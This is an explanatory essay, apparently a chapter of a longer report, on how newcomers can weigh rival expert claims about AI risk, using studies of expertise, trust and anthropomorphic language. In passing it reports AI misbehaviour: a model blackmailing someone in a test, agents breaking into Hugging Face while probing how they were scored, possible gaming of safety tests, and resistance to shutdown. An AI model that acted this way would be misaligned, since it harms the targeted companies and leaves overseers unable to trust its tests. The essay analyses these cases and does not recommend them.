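It is obvious what a drug company wants its researchers to find, but an AI company may gain from alarming results as well as reassuring ones, as with the blackmail study. Individual experts also have interests on both sides. AI safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have a book to sell. Machine learning researchers have spent their careers on a technology they would rather not think of as deadly. LeCun has founded a company that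 builds a different kind of AI, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has less money at stake, but he has a reputation for foresight to protect. Commentators can have interests too. An AI company that was recruiting engineers sponsored Hanania's post on which experts to trust.

Every expert has some motive, so it is better for a newcomer to look for people who speak against their own interests than to dismiss anyone with a motive. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and his former employer OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He said the staff's fears were "not a marketing stunt", and his resignation makes that easier to believe. On the other side, Summerfield and colleagues work for a government institute that exists because people worry about AI, yet they published a long criticism of the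 evidence that AI systems scheme.

Speaking against one's interests is better evidence of honesty than of accuracy, so Coxon may sincerely believe something false. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a company that stresses safety, so its staff may have had those fears before they saw anything inside it. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they would consult share it.

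### Track records and intuition

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice can't follow the calculations.

Nobody can have a track record on human extinction. Experts do have records on smaller questions, but these don't clearly favour either side. Hinton and LeCun were both right to work on neural networks when most of their colleagues thought it a waste of time. Both have also made predictions that failed. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. LeCun said in 2022 that no model trained only on text would ever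 learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering questions about this correctly. The two erred in opposite directions, and neither mistake shows who is right about extinction. Systematic scores of many experts' forecasts are better evidence than a few memorable mistakes.

When an expert has no track record, a newcomer can ask whether the expert was ever in a position to develop good judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, addressed this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied people such as firefighters and admired their snap decisions, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who were often wrong. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular patterns and the person has had long practice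 with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced neonatal nurses, for example, can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests show it. However confident they feel, stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't work in this kind of environment.

The five links in a judgement about AI risk meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Link | Regular patterns | Prompt feedback |
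|---|---|---|
| Capability | Some, over a year or two | Good for the next model, none for distant ones |
| Training | Some, in models like today's | Fast, but tests can mislead |
| Caution | Yes, from other industries | Slow, and companies keep much of it private |
| Correction | Yes, for familiar kinds of failure | Slow, with few AI cases |
| Harm | Yes for fraud or hacking, none for extinction | Good for small harms, none for extinction |

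None of the links fully meets both conditions. An engineer who has supervised hundreds of training runs may well sense that one is about to fail, and colleagues should listen. But the same engineer has had no practice with machines much more intelligent than people. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and don't notice where their skill ends. So LeCun's feeling that there is nothing to fear deserves no more trust as an intuition than Hinton's feeling that there is. Each may still have a good argument, which people can examine separately.

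Misleading feedback may be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions often came true. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they retrain a model until it passes every safety test, because it may only have learned to pass the tests.

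### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise to recognise an expert in it. This happens when outsiders have no test for expertise in the field and it isn't connected to another field where they do have one. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Nguyen's examples of possible islands include ethics and the appreciation of art.

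Outsiders can recognize skill at building AI systems, because anybody can use a chatbot and see that the people who made it knew what they were doing. It is harder for them to recognize who can tell whether a future, much more capable system will do what people want, because nobody can demonstrate that ability yet. Skill in machine learning is related and outsiders can test for it, but experts disagree about how much skill with today's models helps in predicting much more capable ones.

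Nguyen worries most that islands will produce what he calls runaway echo chambers. People with poor judgement choose bad experts because those experts sound right to them, learn from them, and then choose worse experts with more confidence. Field's respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. A newcomer who already thinks of AI as a tool will find the first group sensible and the second hysterical. After a month of reading the first group, the newcomer will be surer of that judgement without having tested it.

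Nguyen thinks newcomers on an island are at risk but not helpless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that comparing rival experts won't reliably give a novice a better justified judgement. This may well be right for the question of whether a superhuman system would obey people. It seems too pessimistic for questions such as whether a particular benchmark is faulty, where the experts can show an outsider a correct answer that the test rejects.

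### How much a newcomer has to learn

A newcomer could also try to gain some expertise. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) that this doesn't require learning to do research. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He couldn't do their calculations or build their instruments, but he could discuss both.

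Collins and Evans tested the idea with an imitation game. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two people, one a member of the group and one pretending to be, and then has to say which is which. Colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, presumably because they had heard others talk about colour all their lives. People with normal colour vision were much worse at passing as colour-blind. People without perfect pitch also failed to pass as having it.

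Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them. Nine researchers read the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

This striking result rests on one very unusual sociologist and seven questions. Written answers in ordinary language also don't test whether someone can do the mathematics. The philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus objected that people who have never done an activity can't fully master its language, because part of the meaning comes from doing it. Cheating on the test has also become easier since 2006, because anyone can now ask a language model to write the answers. The most important limitation for a newcomer is that interactional expertise, which lets someone join the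 experts' conversation, isn't enough to judge which expert is right when they disagree.

Few voters or officials can spend decades in a laboratory, and many will try to learn from research papers instead. Collins and Evans think this is riskier than it looks, because an outsider can't tell from the papers which ones specialists take seriously. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, told parliament that a large scientific literature showed the HIV drug AZT to be dangerously toxic. Such papers existed, but mainstream specialists had already considered the drug's side effects and judged that its benefits were greater. The same mistake is easy to make with AI research, because much of it appears online before peer review.

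Talking to specialists is a better use of a newcomer's time than reading alone. A legislator needs interactional expertise only in the part of AI they are making decisions about. If a committee has to decide which evaluations to require, a staff member could spend several months talking to people who run them and ask each one which well-known results they ignore and why. That should be enough to tell a current dispute from one that specialists settled years ago.

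A newcomer can also adapt the imitation game to check their own understanding. Before rejecting LeCun's view, or Hinton's, they can write half a page defending it and put it next to half a page by someone who holds it. If a person who shares that view can immediately tell which one is fake, the newcomer doesn't yet understand the view well enough to reject it.

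## Mistakes that come from not knowing how AI systems work

A newcomer who takes the trouble to talk to specialists will mostly hear familiar words, some of which don't mean what they seem to.

### Borrowed words

| Word | What a newcomer tends to infer | What specialists usually mean | Effect on a judgement of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The system enjoys it and craves more | A score that the training algorithm uses to adjust the parameters | Inflates it, or shrinks it if withholding rewards looks like an easy way to keep control |
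| Goal | A lasting desire | What developers score in training, or a line in the user's instructions | Either, because neither shows what the model will pursue in a new situation |
| Hallucination | A brief malfunction that anyone would notice | A false statement that the model produces in the same way as its true ones | Shrinks it |
| Deception | A liar with a plan | Output that misleads people, whatever lies behind it | Inflates it, or shrinks it if the newcomer decides that machines can't lie and ignores the result |

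The word "reward" causes the most confusion because it suggests that AI systems crave something. METR thought the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which can sound as if they craved a high score. A more mundane explanation is that training had favoured whatever scored well, and knowing how a test is scored helps an agent do that. This explanation doesn't require the agents to want a reward, though it doesn't make the break-in less harmful.

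In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned colleagues against "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that a programmer picks because it is easy to remember, and a wishful one, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, labels part of a program that nobody has shown to understand anything or to have a goal. McDermott suggested calling the part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Experts make this mistake too, and Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that McDermott admitted to making it himself.

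Researchers have given parts of neural networks human-sounding names too, such as "attention" and "memory", and they use similar words for training and behaviour. A newcomer can still use McDermott's trick by reading "deception" in a headline about a model as "behaviour G0034" and then looking for what the researchers saw. The trick removes only the name's influence on the reader, and the behaviour itself may still be alarming.

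Anthropomorphic wording may not change many people's minds. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read one of two versions of a text about AI, several pages long. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on matters such as whether humans might lose control of AI. A separate group read articles about AI catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. The paper leaves open the possibility that anthropomorphic wording changes views slowly, over years of exposure. The study also measured opinions rather than understanding, so it could have missed people who kept the same opinion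 for a worse reason.

### "It only does what someone programmed it to do"

A bank's software charges a fee because a programmer wrote a rule, and if the fee is wrong, someone can find the rule and correct it. People who assume AI models work the same way mistakenly conclude that a model will do no harm unless somebody tells it to, and that its developers can delete any bad behaviour once they see it. Some also think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database or follows a script.

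A model's behaviour comes from parameters set by training, so developers can't correct it by deleting a rule. They have to train the model again, and they can't be sure what else will change. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), for example, researchers trained small models on first-person reactions that fitted a particular belief, such as being incapable, and compared them with models trained on the opposite. In a Llama model, the rate of changing an answer after pushback shifted by 19 to 37 points. In a Qwen and a Gemma model, it shifted by about one point or less. Nobody could have predicted that difference from reading the training text alone.

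The belief usually makes AI look safer than it is. It can also lead people to suspect the wrong person, since a newcomer who hears that a model threatened someone may conclude that an engineer wanted it to. Overcorrecting is also a mistake, because developers do choose the data and the scoring, and they write ordinary code around the model that controls which files and websites it can reach.

### "It isn't conscious, so it can't be after anything"

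A machine can pursue a goal without having feelings. A chess program presumably feels nothing about winning, but it will give up its queen to win, and if its opponent blocks one attack it finds another. Many newcomers assume that pursuing something requires feelings because it involves feelings in people, so they conclude that talk of AI seeking power belongs in films. To judge the danger from a system, people need to know whether it picks actions that lead to some result and changes them when something gets in the way.

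Researchers can study whether a model acts on its beliefs without settling whether machines have experiences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about probabilities to infer a hidden "belief", meaning a number in a statistical model, and tested whether it predicted the models' decisions. Weak models' decisions were only loosely connected to this number. Stronger models came closer to acting whenever it passed a threshold, and their decisions were easier to predict in subject areas the researchers had not used before. These results show consistency from one decision to the next, but not that a model will stick to a plan for a week.

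People who accept that a machine can pursue a goal often also attribute human motives to it, such as resentment or a fear of death. This leads them to overestimate the risk and choose the wrong remedy. If an agent resists shutdown because it would leave a task unfinished, its developers should look at how they trained it to finish tasks instead of trying to reassure it.

### Mistaking the product for the model

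ChatGPT is a product, and the language model is one part of it. Max H makes this distinction in a comment on Matthew Barnett's LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). A language model can only give a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Other software picks a fragment, feeds it back in, and turns some of the output into searches, emails or commands.

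People who don't know how AI systems work can confuse a model with the software around it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison and gets a refusal may decide that the model is safe. This underestimates the risk, because the refusal may have come from a separate filter, which a thief who copied the model's parameters would not run. If an AI office assistant deletes a firm's records, an employee may decide that the model is uncontrollable. This probably overestimates the risk, because the firm could have prevented the loss by not giving the assistant permission to delete anything. The surrounding software also affects what a model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles showed.

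### Expecting AI to be good at what people are good at

An examiner who has seen a student do calculus doesn't test addition, because anyone who can do calculus can add. People make similar inferences about AI, which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formalize in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* as the "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). This is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model *f* will answer a question *x* correctly, after they have seen its answer to another question *x*′.

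Their example compares two models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and no others. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both may see that the first can only do arithmetic and use it only for that, while trusting the second with all of mathematics. If the user's questions divide equally among the three subjects, the first model makes no mistakes on the questions it is given, and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

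Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different one, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples this way across 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. BERT could also predict fairly well which new pairs would change people's estimates, so people generalise consistently.

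The researchers then scored eight models on how well they fitted these expectations. Each answer earned

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Confidence in a right answer adds to the score, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The weight α says how much the doubt counts, and it corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. For a user who needs 50% confidence (α = 1), GPT-4 came first with 0.569. For a cautious user who needs 99% (α = 99), GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can induce false confidence, because their good answers lead people to expect too much of the rest.

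That conclusion rests on a gap of 0.013, so the ranking is less well supported than the definition. At α = 99 the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so the gap means people would have been only slightly more confident in GPT-4's mistakes than in Alpaca's. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates, and nobody in the study used any of the models for anything risky.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the habit directly in *Human Learning about AI*, using 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for people, participants lowered their forecast for a human by 6.5 points and their forecast for ChatGPT by 3.2 points, although the ChatGPT forecast should not have changed.

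They also showed parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but it is a more humanlike mistake. Participants who saw the less humanlike mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot, even though it was mostly accurate, and 39% of them later chose a link to it, compared with 49% of the others.

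In another of their experiments, participants chose between a human and an AI for easy and hard problems, and saw the result each time. The AI was better only at the hard ones. After 60 rounds, 55% of the people who had used an AI with a name and a typing effect divided the work correctly, compared with 73% of those who had used a plain "black box". The evidence is modest because there were only 117 participants, but it suggests that a human appearance can affect how people use AI, even if human vocabulary hardly affects their opinions about it, as Hou and colleagues found.

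In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed from task to task. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. The carryover between tasks agrees with *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which reported that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't.

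Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same habit but mostly didn't. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw diagrams, with errors on either the simple ones or the complex ones, and then bid to use it. The habit would have led people to bid less after seeing errors on simple diagrams. The average bid was $0.23 after those errors and $0.25 after errors on complex diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both patterns of error were easy to spot, and people may not mind a tool with unusual weaknesses if they can see what those are. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might exist among people who seldom read or watch anything about AI, which is worrying for newcomers in particular.

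The habit would do little harm if AI found the same things difficult as people do, and to some extent it does. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, the models did better on questions that human experts rated as easier. But there are large exceptions:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong, according to *The Shared Word* (2026), and the researchers could not find a single reason why.
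- On French trivia topics that models knew little about, they did hardly better than guessing even on beginners' questions, while people's scores fell gradually as questions got harder (*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) had five people answer for comparison).
- *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people got right. The answer was "lantern", and GPT-4o often answered "torch".

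Asking a model what it can do doesn't help much. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and that more capable models were not reliably better at judging this. A single trial is also weak evidence of what a model can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's failure to a child failing a test because she didn't understand the wording.

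A newcomer who expects an AI's abilities to develop together, as a person's do, may see a model fail at something a child can do and decide that it is too stupid to be dangerous. Another may see it pass a law exam and decide that it could run a law firm or organize a coup. A system with uneven abilities could become very good at breaking into computers while it still struggled to book a holiday, so people who expect general competence to come first and give everyone warning could miss the danger.

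### Facts that have expired

Facts about what AI models can do go out of date faster than most facts about technology. Someone who learned in 2024 that ChatGPT miscounted the letters in "strawberry" learned something true of certain models at the time, but may still be repeating it as a fact about AI. Dreyfuss and Raux mention the miscounting, and they warn readers not to take their own results with ChatGPT 3.5 as a description of the best models. A fact can become misleading within six months. A newcomer who relied in September 2026 on the best models' ARC-AGI-3 scores from March would have been wrong by more than 60 points.

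People who judge AI by its old limitations underestimate the risk, but they can also overestimate it by relying on old scandals. Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a 2025 test is evidence about how developers were training models then. Before citing it as an example of what AI does now, people should check whether anyone has repeated the test on a current model.

Some facts about AI systems go out of date more slowly. For example, training rather than a programmer has set the behaviour of every language model in this report. A newcomer with limited time should learn facts like this first. Facts about abilities and safeguards change faster, so it helps to remember which model and month they apply to.

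### The argument that human values are too hard to specify

One well-known case for alarm needs almost no knowledge of how developers train models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, did much to spread it. In its popular form it has four steps:

1. A powerful machine will pursue whatever objective its builders give it.
2. The builders have to write that objective down.
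3. Human values are so complicated that they will leave something out.
4. The machine will sacrifice whatever they left out.

Yudkowsky used the example of a genie who hears you wish for your mother to be outside a burning building and throws her out of it. Soares used the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Anyone who has read a badly drafted contract can follow this reasoning, and it seems to be about human values rather than computers.

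The second step is about computers, though, so Ben Garfinkel's objection that machine learning produces behaviour nobody can specify does apply to it. MIRI had made a similar point in its 2017 research agenda: nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a program can learn one. MIRI proposed that machines learn values in a similar way, so the careful version of the argument was about whether that learning would work.

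Then language models learned a great deal about what people value from ordinary text. By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore think the problem easier than it once had. He separated three things that people often run together:

- a machine that understands human values, which isn't enough on its own because the machine might lie about them or stay silent
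- a usable judge, meaning something people can ask whether an outcome is good and that answers about as well as a person would
- a machine that cares about those values and acts on them

On Barnett's reading, MIRI never doubted the first but expected both the second and the third to be hard. He quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 came close to doing that, so he concluded that one of the two problems was largely on its way to being solved, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone.

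Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting those values into the system's preferences, where their complexity gives the builders more to get wrong. A system can understand values without sharing them, as a con man understands what his victims care about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are probably an example of this in machines, since a model of that generation, if asked, would almost certainly have answered that breaking into a company's computers was wrong.

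Supporters of Barnett's view answer that a judge is useful even if it has no preferences, because developers can build it into a system and train the system to follow it. One critic replied that you could also program a machine to phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Another commenter pointed out that the stranger is slower than the machine and knows little about the decision, but neither is true of a language model inside the system.

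Part of the dispute is about what MIRI used to believe, which Barnett himself thinks matters much less than what it argues now. A colleague of Yudkowsky's conceded that neither of them had expected machines to handle language so well so early. Three other disagreements are relevant to the risk.

Three questions remain open. The first is whether anyone can tell a model that prefers something from one that only predicts what people would prefer. Some commenters asked what evidence could support the confident claim that GPT-4 was "only predicting", and nobody offered a test that both sides accepted. The second is how good the judge has to be. Barnett thinks the level of an ordinary person is enough, but a very capable system that searches for whatever the judge will approve may find the rare cases where the judge is wrong. The third is how much of the good behaviour would survive in a more powerful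 system. Yudkowsky counts the arrival of language models as a small reason for hope and the opacity of neural networks as a much bigger reason for fear.

Developers don't have to write human values down, so a newcomer alarmed only by the genie should now be less alarmed. Someone who feels calm after a thoughtful conversation about ethics with a chatbot has seen evidence of the first two things on Barnett's list, but very little about the third.

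Vojta Kovarik, who sides with Yudkowsky on the main point, accepts that current models care about people's preferences in some sense and doubts only that they do so robustly. He said he would change his mind if there were a language model that users couldn't talk out of its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. A newcomer could follow the news for that, but would need to check whether a reported success came from the model itself or from the product around it, such as those filters.

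## Why outsiders misjudge how much they understand

Someone who knows they don't understand what "reward" means in machine learning can ask. Most technical mistakes about AI are harder to catch, because the people who make them feel they already understand the subject well enough.

### Trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) is mainly about experts who make judgments outside their own field. One example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

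Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Success in one field gives people confidence in others without giving them the evidence or skill those fields require. Ballantyne points out that Socrates noticed this in the craftsmen of Athens, who thought they were wise about everything else because they were good at their crafts. Recognising a bad judgement in a field also takes some knowledge of that field, so outsiders tend not to notice their own bad judgements.

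The problem is worst with hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes geology, palaeontology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four. Questions about AI risk are at least as mixed. Machine learning researchers trespass on political science when they assert that governments will step in before anything terrible happens, and political scientists trespass on machine learning when they assert that language models can't plan.

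Ballantyne argues that people who realise they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident, even if they can't find a mistake in their own reasoning. They can resist this only with a good defence, and he considers three:

- "The other field has nothing relevant to offer." This is a fair reason to ignore astrologers. But people need to know a field quite well before they can tell that it is worthless, and researchers are often unfairly dismissive of work they don't do.
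- "My own field's evidence settles the question." If so, it is odd that informed people are still arguing about it.
- "My skills carry over." Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences, and he spends the most time on it.

Skills sometimes carry over to new tasks. In an experiment in Cincinnati, boys shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But the new task was nearly the same as the old one, and in the same place. Children in Brazil who did sums easily while selling peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, including a boy who answered 36 and explained that you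 add in problems like this.

General advice such as "look for other explanations" also fails when people don't know enough to think of any. A newcomer may remember to ask what the results of an AI test were compared with, but still not know which comparison is missing.

Ballantyne recommends learning the other field, keeping to narrower questions, or working with someone from that field who can check the answer. He leaves laypeople aside, but he and Dunning apply the idea to them too in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*. They describe a survey in which people who knew little about scientific method were much more likely to dismiss scientists' conclusions on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. These people thought scientists could say whatever they liked and used data only for show. The survey suggests that some people reject experts without knowing what limits an expert's claims,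 though it doesn't show that ignorance caused the distrust.

### Reasons to cross the boundary anyway

The economics writer Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never settles who decides where a field's boundaries lie. In practice, experts decide by recognising each other, and a group can do that for years without having the expertise it claims. Smith calls this "squatting" and accuses string theorists and one school of macroeconomists of it. He also thinks Ballantyne neglects the good that outsiders do. They bring new ideas, make insiders work harder, and face less pressure to conform. For example, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci contradicted official advice early in the Covid pandemic by arguing that masks were useful, and Smith says the experts later admitted she was right.

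Smith picks examples of outsiders who were right and Ballantyne picks examples of outsiders who were wrong, so neither shows which is more common. Smith does cite one experiment, in which researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups than for its own. But a manufacturer can test a novel knee pad and discard it if it fails, while nobody can yet test a novel opinion about whether a superhuman AI would obey people. Ballantyne also doesn't object to outsiders who investigate a question, only to those who are confident of the answer.

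Another objection is that fields overlap, so someone who crosses a boundary often isn't trespassing. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant for a patient who can't absorb enough nutrition to qualify for one. The haematologist in charge of the patient is right to refuse, even though the oncologist is the cancer specialist. An experienced estate agent may also spot a mistake in a lender's mortgage documents. But this kind of authority covers only the overlap, so a hospital's lawyer can explain the legal criteria for brain death but shouldn't choose the settings on a ventilator.

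Newcomers to AI can use their expertise from other fields where those fields overlap with AI, and this is a better guide for them than a general warning to keep out. Someone who has spent years regulating drugs knows how companies present unwelcome trial results, and much of that knowledge applies to a company's report on its own AI model. But it doesn't help them judge whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A person has to know where the overlap ends, and people who have just started learning about AI may be especially bad at this.

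### The beginner's bubble

In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2017), the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning report six studies of how confidence changes as people learn. In four of them, participants learned a task from experience. One task was to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms. The symptoms were only a rough guide to the disease, so a sensible participant would have stayed somewhat unsure.

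According to Hot Air (2022), participants' confidence rose far above their accuracy after only a handful of correct diagnoses. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble" and traced it to the error-filled theories participants had eagerly built from their first few cases. Later cases exposed some of the errors, and confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved. *Overconfidence among beginners* also reports that confidence later began to rise again.

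These results differ from the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who know least are the most confident. They are also less open to a statistical objection to that effect. Silicon Canals reports that Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that much of the pattern could come from how researchers compare scores with self-ratings. People's guesses about their scores match their real scores only loosely, and most people rate themselves above average, so the lowest scorers would overrate themselves the most even if everyone judged themselves equally well. This objection doesn't explain the beginner's bubble, which is about how confidence changes with practice.

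The people diagnosing zombies found out when they were wrong. A newcomer to AI risk who reads three articles and forms a theory about whether AI will destroy humanity gets no such feedback. The newcomer may hold the theory for years and may take the lack of contradiction as a sign that it is right.

### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent about 13 minutes on the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

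In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare 89 attendees' answers before and after the event. Attendees chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely extinction or severe disempowerment is if AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but these figures exaggerate the change because the median only moved from one range to the next. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 attendees didn't change their answer.

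The people who changed most were those who had known least about the subject:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People with little familiarity with the subject gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Before the event, familiarity had made no significant difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, people who were more familiar with the subject tended to give lower estimates.

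Kestin and Soares think the rise in confidence suggests people had really revised their beliefs and felt clearer about them. The rise could also have been a beginner's bubble, because an hour is long enough to pick up a theory but not to find out what is wrong with it. People hearing an argument for the first time should change their minds more than people who took it into account years ago, so a large change isn't in itself a sign of gullibility. The survey can't show whether anyone's estimate became more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability.

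The study also has more ordinary limits. The audience was self-selected, and only about half of the 180 or so people there completed both surveys. Two experts moved down, which is far too few to show a trend. Attendees rated their own familiarity after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known. Soares was both the only speaker and a co-author of the study. A more informative test would bring the same newcomers back a week later to hear an equally good speaker who thinks the danger is small. If they left agreeing with that speaker just as confidently, their confidence after the first talk meant very little.

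### When a convincing argument is no evidence

When the blogger Scott Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos*, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. Reading other crackpots finally helped. Several were nearly as convincing, but they couldn't all be right, since Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore any further arguments, however good they sounded. He calls this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness" in an essay of the same name, published in 2013 and again in 2019.

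The reasoning is the same as in Goldman's example of experts who agree with each other. A listener who finds an argument convincing should multiply the odds that its conclusion is true by the chance they would be convinced if it were true, divided by the chance they would be convinced if it were false. If the two chances are equal, the listener's estimate should not change. Suppose a newcomer would be convinced 90% of the time if the conclusion were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The ratio is then 1.125, which should raise an estimate of 10% to only about 11%. At Harvard, the people with little familiarity raised their estimates by 12 points on average. For someone who started at 50%, that rise implies a ratio of about 1.6. That ratio isn't absurd, but few newcomers could say whether their own judgement is good enough to justify it.

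Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he doesn't recommend ignoring arguments about everything. He also admits that somebody has to take strange arguments seriously, or nobody would discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

Ignoring arguments one can't judge does more harm with AI risk than with ancient history. Alexander could rely on archaeologists, who mostly agree about Velikovsky. Experts on AI risk disagree, so newcomers who stop listening are left with whatever they happened to believe first, which may have come from a film. People usually defend themselves by rejecting anything that sounds weird, which works badly for a technology that keeps doing weird things. A few years ago, most people would have found it weird to hear that about 700 AI agents would join an attack on a company during a test. People who never listen to arguments about AI also won't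 get better at judging them.

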